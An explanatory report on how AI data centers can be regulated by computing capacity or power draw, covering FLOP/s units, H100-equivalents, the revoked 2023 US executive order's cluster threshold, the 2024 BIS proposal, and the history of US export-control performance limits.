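# Computing capacity and power draw as regulated units for AI facilities

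## What does it mean to regulate an AI facility by its computing capacity or its power?

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, which are buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the networking, power and cooling equipment they need. Many AI rules apply to the model and impose duties on a developer whose training run exceeds a stated number of arithmetic operations. Other rules and proposals apply to the building. They set a threshold in operations per second, number of standard chips or megawatts. Depending on the rule, an operator whose facility would exceed the threshold must report it, get a license, admit inspectors or not build it at all.

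The thresholds vary widely. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, asked for reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would allow no more than 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities. Comparing such thresholds takes some care, because each unit involves an unstated choice of number format, chip, or the point in the electrical system where power is measured.

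### Total computation and rate

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A FLOP count gives the total arithmetic in a job, such as one training run. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) gives the rate at which hardware can do arithmetic, and the broader OP/s also includes operations on whole numbers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between states, treats the total as a stock and the rate as a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP per second) for a day, or 86,400 seconds, does 86,400 petaFLOP. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate, which makes the two easier to confuse.

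A training-compute threshold is a legal line in total FLOP for one model. A capacity threshold is a legal line in FLOP/s, or in chip-equivalents, for a cluster or facility. Time connects them:

total FLOP = peak rate × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A limit on the rate of computation can enforce a limit on the total. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip, have a combined peak of about 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s and would finish a run of that size in 28 hours at full speed, or in about three days at 40 percent of full speed. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed and five at 40 percent. Scher and colleagues want to make an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be worth attempting.

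### What a chip's rated speed leaves open

Capacity thresholds normally use the theoretical peak, the highest rate a chip's specifications allow. Real workloads fall short of this peak, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) attributes partly to program efficiency, data delivery and cooling. The peak is still practical to use because anyone who knows the type and number of chips can calculate it from a datasheet without monitoring the machines.

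But a chip has several peak rates, depending on the number format. A computer can store a number in 16 bits, or less precisely in 8 or 4, and the same chip can process more of the shorter numbers each second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* lists separate rates for formats from 4 to 64 bits for the H100 and two of its successors. If a law sets a number of operations per second without specifying a format, an operator and a regulator can disagree in good faith by a factor of two or more about the same building's capacity. Scher and colleagues address this in their count of total FLOP by using the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

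Sparsity can double the advertised peak rate again. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip zeros that fall in a set pattern, and the company advertises a peak rate for data with that pattern. Other data gets no speedup, so it matters whether a legal text uses the sparse rate or the ordinary ("dense") one.

A regulator also has to decide which chips to add together. Chips form a cluster if their network lets them work on one job, and training requires them to exchange a lot of data. *Green500* (2026), an account of power measurements on a cluster called Kuma, describes servers in which four H100s exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, or 7,200 gigabits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower threshold for links between servers, 25 gigabits per second, which is still faster than internet connections outside data centers. Their definition also treats chips that are physically co-located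 as a cluster, so an operator could not reduce a cluster's counted size by unplugging the cables between two rows of racks.

### H100-equivalents and Total Processing Performance

The H100-equivalent expresses the computing capacity of a mixed collection of chips as one number. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion FLOP/s, the peak rate of one H100 for dense 16-bit operations. A chip with half that rate counts as half an H100, and a facility's capacity is the sum over its chips.

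US export controls use another unit, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which removes most of the ambiguity about formats by multiplying the rate by the number of bits. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each of these as two operations, so the rate on a datasheet is twice the MacTOPS. For the H100, that rate is 989 at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. If the chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is the same (1,978 × 8 = 15,824).

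The number 15,824 is both the TPP of one H100 (989 trillion FLOP/s × 16 bits) and the combined rate, in trillion FLOP/s, of sixteen H100s (989 × 16 chips). The combined rate also appears in the draft treaty. The TPP of sixteen H100s is 253,184.

Export rules already use TPP as a legal unit. Under the 2025 text, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to any country, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A January 15 rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided that their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and other conditions are met.

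As the bandwidth condition suggests, TPP and the H100-equivalent are incomplete measures because they count only arithmetic, while a chip that answers users' queries often waits for data from memory. NVIDIA's H20 has a 16-bit rate of about 148 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.15 H100-equivalents, yet it has 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing services. A hall full of H20s may therefore serve many more users than one would expect from its H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues concede that memory matters in training but judge that it matters less than operations per second.

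### Which megawatts?

A power threshold looks simpler, and the unit at least needs no datasheet. Still, a law that says "megawatts" could mean any of these:

- IT load, the power that the servers, storage and network equipment draw.
- Facility load, which adds cooling, losses in power conversion and everything else on the site. Engineers divide facility load by IT load to get the power usage effectiveness (PUE); a PUE of 1.25 means a quarter more power than the computers use.
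- Contracted grid connection, the most that the grid operator has agreed to deliver. An operator may secure it long before filling the building, and a site with its own generators can use more than its connection supplies.
- Average draw, the energy consumed over a period divided by its length. It falls whenever machines stand idle.

IT load, facility load and design capacity can differ widely. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* describes a small site with an IT load of 54.5 kilowatts and a PUE of at most 1.25, which gives a facility load of at most about 68 kilowatts. The project's documents also listed 180 kilowatts. As a measured load, that would imply a PUE of 3.3, far above the limit, so the paper concludes that 180 kilowatts must be the design capacity of the electrical distribution, including room for expansion. If the site were a thousand times larger, a 100-megawatt threshold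 would cover it if applied to design capacity, but not if applied to either load.

Operators can also change the power draw without changing the hardware. Kuma has 84 servers with four H100s each, 336 chips in all, and its engineers tested it with per-chip power caps of 350, 500 and 700 watts. The chips alone can draw up to 235 kilowatts at the highest cap and 118 at the lowest, but the cluster contains 336 H100-equivalents at every cap, according to the datasheet. The measured draw also depends on which equipment is metered. The readings for one submission included the network, the administrative servers and the shared storage as well as the compute servers.

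### From chips to megawatts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Both papers cite the same NVIDIA datasheet for a server with eight H100s, so the difference has little to do with the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* compares facilities in powers of ten, from 100 chips to 100,000, and 1 kilowatt per chip is precise enough for that. The higher figure is close to the maximum draw of the full server, including its processors, memory and fans. An estimate of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts each, is in line with the higher figure, which is why it seems inconsistent with 10 megawatts for 10,000.

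| What the figure includes | Per H100 | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own rating | 0.7 kW | 7 MW |
| Rounded figure for chip and server | 1.0 kW | 10 MW |
| Full server at its maximum | 1.3 kW | 13 MW |
| Full server plus cooling and losses, at a PUE of 1.25 | 1.6 kW | 16 MW |

The last row is simple multiplication, and a site with better cooling would have a lower figure. One megawatt of IT load powers roughly 770 to 1,000 H100s. The 2023 order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, which would draw an IT load of 100 to 130 megawatts.

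This conversion holds only for H100s. An H20 is rated at about 400 watts, and it takes nearly seven of them to match the arithmetic performance of one H100. Matching 10,000 H100s with H20s would therefore take about 27 megawatts for the chips alone, compared with 7 megawatts for the H100s. Newer chips do more operations per watt than the H100, so they need less power for the same computing capacity.

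### What happens above the line

Above a reporting threshold, the operator must tell an authority that the facility exists, and usually who owns it and how big it is. Above a licensing threshold, the operator needs permission first. Above an inspection threshold, the authority sends people or monitoring devices into the building, and above a prohibition threshold, the facility is banned. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the thresholds in treaty proposals into "strict" ones, above which the activity is illegal, and "regulated" ones. In two of the proposals they examined, "regulated" means a license is required, and in the draft by Scher and colleagues it means monitoring. Some drafts use both kinds on one scale, requiring licenses starting at one rate and imposing a ban starting at a higher one.

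The unit has to be more exact when the rule's consequences are more serious. If a crude reporting threshold mistakenly covers a weather-forecasting center, the center has to file an unnecessary form, but a ban with the same flaw would close it.

### Why the facility, and what its size cannot show

One advantage of regulating data centers instead of models is that a rule-maker who wants to restrain AI development can act before training starts, while the data center is still being built. Nobody can measure the total FLOP of a training run until the run is under way or over, and the developer holds much of the evidence. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, note that governments often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure this information.

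A building with thousands of expensive, specialized chips is also harder to hide than a file of model weights, and an enforcer can switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this for their worst case, where the operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point if monitoring leaves doubts.

A capacity limit on a facility restricts both training and inference (running models for users), whereas a training-compute threshold counts only training. The limit also bounds the total computation for all the models in the building. For example, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak do about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, however the operator divides them among projects. A capacity limit therefore suits someone worried about millions of AI agents running in parallel, but it is too broad for someone who wants to stop new models while leaving existing services alone.

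The main drawback is that computing capacity does not show what the machines are doing. One hall may be training a frontier model while an identical one runs a climate simulation. Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they use aggregate capacity to decide what their draft covers, and their examples include every supercomputer. Power is even less specific. A steady load of 10 megawatts could be a data center, an aluminum smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 count by the US Energy Information Administration of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts.

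A register of large facilities therefore covers only part of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for hidden data centers from accounting for the use of known ones. A facility threshold helps with the search because any undeclared site above it is a violation, whatever runs there. Accounting for use requires information from inside the facility. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could supply much of this from billing records and basic technical data, enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computation a customer has used. In 2024, cloud companies could not answer finer questions, such as what data a model learned from or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

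## What did the 2023 US order require of large computing clusters?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. The order covers many subjects, including watermarks on synthetic images and the screening of DNA orders, and only a few lines concern computing hardware. Those lines introduced the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which California legislators and the Commerce Department reused in 2024.

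### What operators had to report

Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting duties within 90 days. One applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. They had to report to the government on their training plans, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests.

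The other duty concerned hardware and applied whether or not the owner trained any models. Companies, individuals and other entities that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report this, along with the cluster's location and total computing power.

The order did not require operators to name their customers, describe the work on the machines or state how much electricity they used, and they did not need permission to build. It was based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry to judge whether it can support national defense. The same provision also allows inspections of records and premises, but the order used only the power to collect reports.

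### The three conditions

The order left the definition of a large cluster to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until the secretary acted, the duty covered any cluster that met three interim conditions:

- Its machines stood together in a single data center.
- Data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them "transitively".
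- It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

Under the first condition, a company did not have to add up its hardware across data centers. Two data centers with 60,000 H100s each have a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, but neither reaches the threshold alone. At 16 bits, a company that owned both would have had nothing to report, even if a fast link connected them. The order defines 33 terms but not "datacenter", so an operator with eight buildings on one campus could have argued that it had eight data centers.

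"Transitively" means that machines can be connected through a chain of fast links. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct connection. The links had to be faster than 100 Gbit/s, so a network of ordinary 100-gigabit links fell outside the definition.

The third condition is easier to understand alongside the order's training-compute threshold, which required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster with a capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second would do that much work in a million seconds, or 11.6 days, at its theoretical peak. At 40 percent of peak it would need 29 days. The cluster clause therefore covered machines that could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster one-tenth that size would need more than nine months. Its owner would not have had to report the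 hardware, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

The order also used the three conditions for foreign customers of US cloud companies. Section 4.2(c) told the secretary to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Under the interim test, a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met all three conditions. Here the cluster conditions narrowed the duty, because a foreign customer could have rented a cluster half the threshold size, run it for two months instead of one, and trained the same model without triggering a report.

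### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department gave the task to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. It then drafted a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published for comment on September 11.

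The proposal changed the definition of a cluster in four ways.

It raised the network speed threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s. Network equipment comes in standard speeds such as 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s, so the requirement no longer applied to clusters with 200-gigabit links but still applied to those with 400-gigabit links.

It also dropped the condition about a single data center. Machines in several buildings or on several campuses would have formed one cluster if links of the required speed joined them. The company with two data centers of 60,000 H100s would therefore have been covered if the connection between them was fast enough. The change also removed the need to argue about what "datacenter" means.

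The other two changes affected how companies count operations. BIS added the words "without sparsity", which ruled out NVIDIA's doubled sparse rates. It also added a note requiring companies to count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, as chip makers do. Counting it as one would have halved a cluster's calculated capacity, so an operator would have needed about 202,000 H100s at 16 bits before it had to report. The proposal did not specify a number format.

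Reports would have been due every quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each would have had to list any "applicable activities" that the company planned for the six months after the due date. These activities were acquiring or developing a cluster above the threshold and conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations. BIS would therefore have learned of a new cluster some months before it was running, as long as the company kept to its plans.

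The notice would be only an email, and BIS would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify a point. A company that had reported once and had nothing more to declare would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop notifying BIS.

The duty applied to US citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A US company would have had to report a cluster in Indonesia or Portugal. The rule did not define "possession", which left some doubt about whether a developer that rents an entire cluster from a cloud company would have had to report it.

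The proposed regulation was vaguer about clusters than the order. It listed four topics for follow-up questions: training activities, model weights, safety tests, and other information about the safety of models or risks to national security. The location and total computing power of each cluster, which the order required companies to report, appear in the proposal's introduction but not in that list. BIS could still have asked for them, because the list was not exhaustive.

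BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters in September 2024, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The cost of the hardware also suggests that small firms were unlikely to have to report. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization estimates the size of AI data centers, puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load. At full load, 101,000 H100s and their servers draw about 130 megawatts, and Epoch adds 14 percent for the rest of the IT equipment. The total is about 150 megawatts, which would cost $5.7 billion at that rate.

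### The same definition in California

While BIS was drafting its rule, California legislators used nearly the same cluster definition in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines transitively connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second, that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this wording in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The bill passed both houses at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

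The speeds and the capacity came from the federal order, but the condition about a single data center did not. The duty was also different. A cloud company whose cluster met the definition would have needed written procedures for customers who wanted enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and it would have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train one. It would not have had to send the state a report about its cluster.

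| | Executive order, October 2023 | California bill, August 2024 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | No condition | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Operations per second | 10^20 | At least 10^20 | More than 10^20 |
| Sparse peak rates | Not addressed | Not addressed | Excluded |
| Number format | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
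| Main duty for clusters | Report to the Commerce Department | Check certain customers | Quarterly notice to BIS |

The bill also had different rules for revising its thresholds. It required a state agency to set a new training-compute threshold for models from 2027, but included no provision for changing the fixed number in its cluster definition.

### The objections, and the department's reasons

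The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a Washington think tank, made the most basic objection to the BIS proposal, that computing power is a poor measure of risk. The rule could cover a harmless model that took an enormous amount of computation and miss a smaller, better-designed one that is dangerous. The Center wanted BIS to replace the compute thresholds with performance thresholds and to keep adjusting them as capabilities change. It thought BIS was out of step with the AI Safety Institute, part of the same department, which had already published draft guidelines for assessing risk by capability in July 2024. It also worried about open-source projects, where volunteers in several countries may work on a model and nobody clearly owns it.

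The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave reasons for the rule that concerned defense supply more than ranking models by danger. It wanted to know how many US companies were developing dual-use models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether the government should stimulate development. It also wanted to know how reliable the models were before the armed forces depended on them, how well the companies guarded them against cyberattacks, and, early on, whether they had dangerous capabilities that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use. When BIS announced the rule, it called the information vital for ensuring that the technology meets strict standards of safety and reliability.

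The Center's argument is strong against the model threshold, because a count of operations is a proxy for capability that gets worse as training methods improve. The argument is much weaker against the cluster clause. A cluster can run any model, so it has no capability score of its own, and anyone who wants to know who owns the country's largest AI machines has to measure the machines somehow. The Center itself accepted that the data would help the government understand US industrial capabilities. Its objection still applies to clusters in one respect. If developers can build dangerous models with far less computation, a list of the largest machines will miss some of the places where they do it.

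Business groups accepted the principle more readily but disputed the paperwork. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year instead of four times, and for 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. CCIA also divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours by 15 companies, got 333 hours a year for each, and said the real number would be far higher, based on its members' experience. It gave no estimate of its own, so it is hard to say how far off BIS was.

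CCIA also said it was unclear what a company should do about a cluster it had already reported and was still operating. The order covered anyone who "possesses" a cluster, but the rule's trigger was acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one, which happens once. CCIA suggested a short confirmation that the cluster was still running. Because computing power can be calculated in several ways, it asked BIS for consistent guidance on which to use. It also objected to sending trade secrets by email and wanted BIS to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

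The advocacy group Encode supported the rule and called it flexible. Encode wanted BIS to keep the power to change the questions and the thresholds, and thought BIS might have to revise them more often if new model designs abruptly changed the cost of training.

### Revocation

None of this became a standing rule. BIS had not finalized its proposed rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes the proposal as not finalized. The entry is weak evidence for the proposal's status in 2026 because it relies on a copy of the text from November 2024, but there is no sign of a final rule.

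The proposed regulation cited as its authority the Defense Production Act, a 2012 order that delegates the president's powers under the act, and Executive Order 14110. Only Executive Order 14110 was revoked. A future Commerce Department could probably still survey cluster owners under the act, as BIS did in January 2024, but that order no longer requires it to.

### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second?

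The number of chips needed is 100,000 divided by the chip's peak rate in petaFLOP/s. The table uses NVIDIA's ratings without sparsity, shown in brackets, for three generations of data-center chips.

| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 321,000 (0.312) | 160,000 (0.624) | 80,000 (1.248) |
| H100 (2022) | 101,000 (0.989) | 50,500 (1.979) | No 4-bit rating |
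| B200 (2024) | 44,400 (2.25) | 22,200 (4.5) | 11,100 (9) |

A legal threshold of 10^20 operations per second can mean anywhere from 11,100 to 321,000 chips. Part of that range comes from progress in hardware, which any limit on total capacity should allow for, since a cluster of 44,400 B200s can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as one of 101,000 H100s. The differences within each row come from the choice of number format, not from any change in the hardware.

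The order did not specify the number of bits at which operations should be counted. It defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and an integer operation in the same way for whole numbers. According to the chip's data sheet, a cluster of 60,000 H100s in one hall peaks at 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits. Because the order's threshold was 10^20, the operator's lawyer could use the 16-bit figure to argue that there was nothing to report, while a regulator could use the 8-bit figure to argue that the report was overdue.

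The words "for training AI" narrow the choice of number format a little, because they suggest the one developers actually use in training, but that format changes. Developers usually used 16-bit numbers when the White House wrote the order, while Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity. On this reading, the threshold fell from 101,000 H100s to 50,500 without an amendment, and it would fall again if 4-bit training became normal. NVIDIA rates Rubin, its new chip for 2026, at 35 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit training and 50 for 4-bit inference. At the training rate, about 2,900 Rubins would reach 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 40 of the 72-chip cabinets NVIDIA sells.

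The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit ratings are for integer operations, which the order expressly counts, but developers used those modes mainly to run finished models. Whether 160,000 A100s counted as a cluster of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI" therefore depends on whether one gives more weight to the operations threshold or to the training purpose.

Counting sparsity widens the gap further under the order and the California bill. The H100's advertised 8-bit rate with sparsity is 3.958 petaFLOP/s, so on the broadest reading 25,300 H100s would reach the threshold, a quarter of the 16-bit number. The BIS proposal removed the factor of two from sparsity but kept the one from number format. CCIA asked for consistent guidance on measuring computing power, which shows that industry had noticed a problem of this kind, though the request did not mention number formats. BIS could have solved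 the number-format problem by writing "at 16 bits" or by using Total Processing Performance, which its export controls already use to correct for number format.

### When did the first cluster cross the threshold?

Epoch AI publishes a table of the computing capacity of large AI data centers by date. It estimates capacity from building permits, company statements, satellite images of cooling equipment, and its knowledge of which companies own which chips. It reports capacity in H100-equivalents, which it defines by the H100's 8-bit rate, while Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit rate. Both definitions give the same number for chips that run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, such as the H100 and B200. A site therefore reaches 10^20 operations per second at about 101,000 H100-equivalents if the order counts 16-bit operations, and at about 50,500 if it counts 8-bit operations.

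No site in the table clearly reached the 16-bit threshold while the order was in force. The closest was Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in 2024. On September 2, 2024, it had a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the number was exactly 100,000, its 16-bit peak was 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1 percent below the threshold. The table gives only two significant figures, so the actual peak could have been above or below the threshold. By February 17, 2025, Colossus 1 had doubled to 200,000 H100-equivalents and was well over the threshold, but President Trump had revoked the order four weeks earlier.

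If the threshold counts 8-bit operations, a site first crossed it sooner. A Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, already had about 80,000 H100-equivalents on August 11, 2024, the first date in the table, and may have passed the threshold of 50,500 earlier. Other sites may have too, since Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

The next table counts the sites above each threshold on four dates, using the latest entry for each site up to that day.

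| Date | Above 10^20 at 16 bits | Above 10^20 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2024 (BIS proposal) | 0 | 2 |
| January 20, 2025 (revocation) | 0 | 6 |
| December 31, 2025 | 11 | 21 |
| June 11, 2026 | 25 | 34 |

In September 2024, whether the cluster clause applied to anyone in Epoch's data depended on the number format. No cluster in the data qualified at 16 bits, which matches the low end of BIS's estimate of "between zero and 15" companies. By June 2026 the format mattered less, because most of the large sites exceeded both thresholds. If sparse peak rates also count, all 39 sites in the table with any working AI chips were above 10^20 by then.

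### How far the count can be trusted

Epoch AI defines a site more loosely than the order defines a cluster. It treats buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an owner or operator. The buildings "may or may not be networked together", so some of the 25 sites may consist of several smaller clusters, each below the threshold. The order's condition about a single data center could split other sites into smaller clusters. Both corrections would lower the count.

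Gaps in the data have the opposite effect. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. Epoch looks for the biggest sites first, so it has probably found a larger share of the clusters above 10^20 than of all AI chips, but some must be missing, especially outside the United States.

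The estimates for individual sites are also uncertain. Epoch expects its figure for a site's IT load to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and it usually calculates computing capacity from IT load. Six of the 25 sites are above the 16-bit threshold by less than a factor of 1.4, and five sites not among the 25 are below it by less than that factor. If all errors within this range went in the same direction, the count for June 2026 could be as low as 19 or as high as 30. Both are far above zero, so these errors would not change the main result.

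Construction dates are the least reliable part of Epoch's table. When Epoch published the table in June 2026, it expected four more sites to pass the 16-bit threshold by mid-August. It also expected a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 990,000 H100-equivalents on November 15, which would have made it the fourth largest in the table. In late November that site was not among the five largest on Epoch's list, so its schedule had evidently slipped.

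### Who would have to report in 2026?

The number of sites above the threshold has grown much faster than the number of companies that own them. Of the 25 sites in June 2026, Google owned seven, Microsoft and Meta four each, Amazon three and SpaceXAI two. Oracle, CoreWeave and Fluidstack, which rent out computing power, had one each. The other two, in China and Malaysia, belong to Alibaba and an owner that Epoch does not name. Eight companies would have accounted for 23 of the reports. Even with the sites that Epoch has missed, BIS's upper estimate of 15 respondents might have been fairly accurate, although each respondent would have had more to report than BIS expected in 2024.

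The companies that train models on this hardware often do not own it. Epoch lists Anthropic as a user of Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and OpenAI as the user of Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch also notes that how a site is divided among its users is often secret. The order asked for no more than the owners, locations and capacities of clusters, which would not reveal this division.

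The largest sites now far exceed the 10^20 threshold. In late November 2026 Colossus 2, also in Memphis, had about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 15 times the threshold at 16 bits and 29 times at 8 bits. Epoch AI's overview *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to the US order's 16-bit threshold and would have matched the largest AI data center in the world in 2024.

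## How have earlier legal limits on computer performance aged?

The United States has restricted exports of computers based on their calculating speed since the early 1990s. This is the longest record of a capacity threshold in law, and it gives some idea of how fast such thresholds go out of date. The export rules determine whether a seller needs a license to ship a machine to a given country, but they do not limit what an American company may build at home.

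### The limits from 1992 to 2006

From August 1991 to April 2006, officials rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP was a calculated maximum, like the theoretical peak in today's rules. In 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers and set looser limits for those it trusted more. Most of the arguments were about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

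*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the limits up to 2002. The first two rows of the table apply to exports in general. The rows from 1996 onward show the fastest computer that a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country could get without an individual license.

| Date of change | Limit | Multiple of the previous limit |
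|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS | New unit |

Between January 1996 and April 2006 the government revised the tier 3 limit six times, or once every 20.5 months on average. The limit stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose four times in 18 months, and after January 2002 did not change for more than four years.

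The limit rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, which is 73 percent a year, or a doubling every 15 months. From 1992 to 2002 it roughly doubled every year, although the earliest limits are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

### Why the revisions came late

In May 1999, a technical committee told the Commerce Department that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The tier 3 limit was then 7,000 MTOPS and did not pass 70,000 until January 2001. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktops in 2004 had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a license for China under the 1996 limit.

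Officials mostly raised the limit to fit what was on sale. The January 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's Itanium chip, which was rated at 6,500 MTOPS. A popular server with 32 of these chips came to 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, objected to this method several times. The law required the president to explain how foreign armed forces could use computers at each new level and how this would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that that year's two justifications covered only some military uses and did not connect them to US security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the case for 190,000 MTOPS again focused on availability, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found the case for the next limit incomplete as well. A limit based on availability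 mainly reflects the state of the market and is a poor guide to which computers are dangerous. Availability is still worth considering, because a license requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere.

Legal procedure added delays. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping certain computers to tier 3 countries. The president had to report to Congress and wait, originally for six months, before raising the speed at which this requirement began. According to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), one such increase raised the notification level to 28,000 MTOPS on February 28, 2001, when the licensing limit had already reached 85,000. The 28,000 level lasted 20 days, until the next one took effect on March 20, according to *High Performance Computer Export* (2001).

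International coordination also took time. The United States sets many of its export limits together with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 40 member states in 2006. The members agreed in December 2002 to raise their common threshold for computers. US rules matched the change a year later, on December 10, 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

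Some limits became outdated because officials overlooked them. One provision exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from an extra license review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledges that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" this figure while they raised the main control level several times. By then, 500 MTOPS was far below the speed of an ordinary desktop.

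### Why MTOPS gave way to another unit

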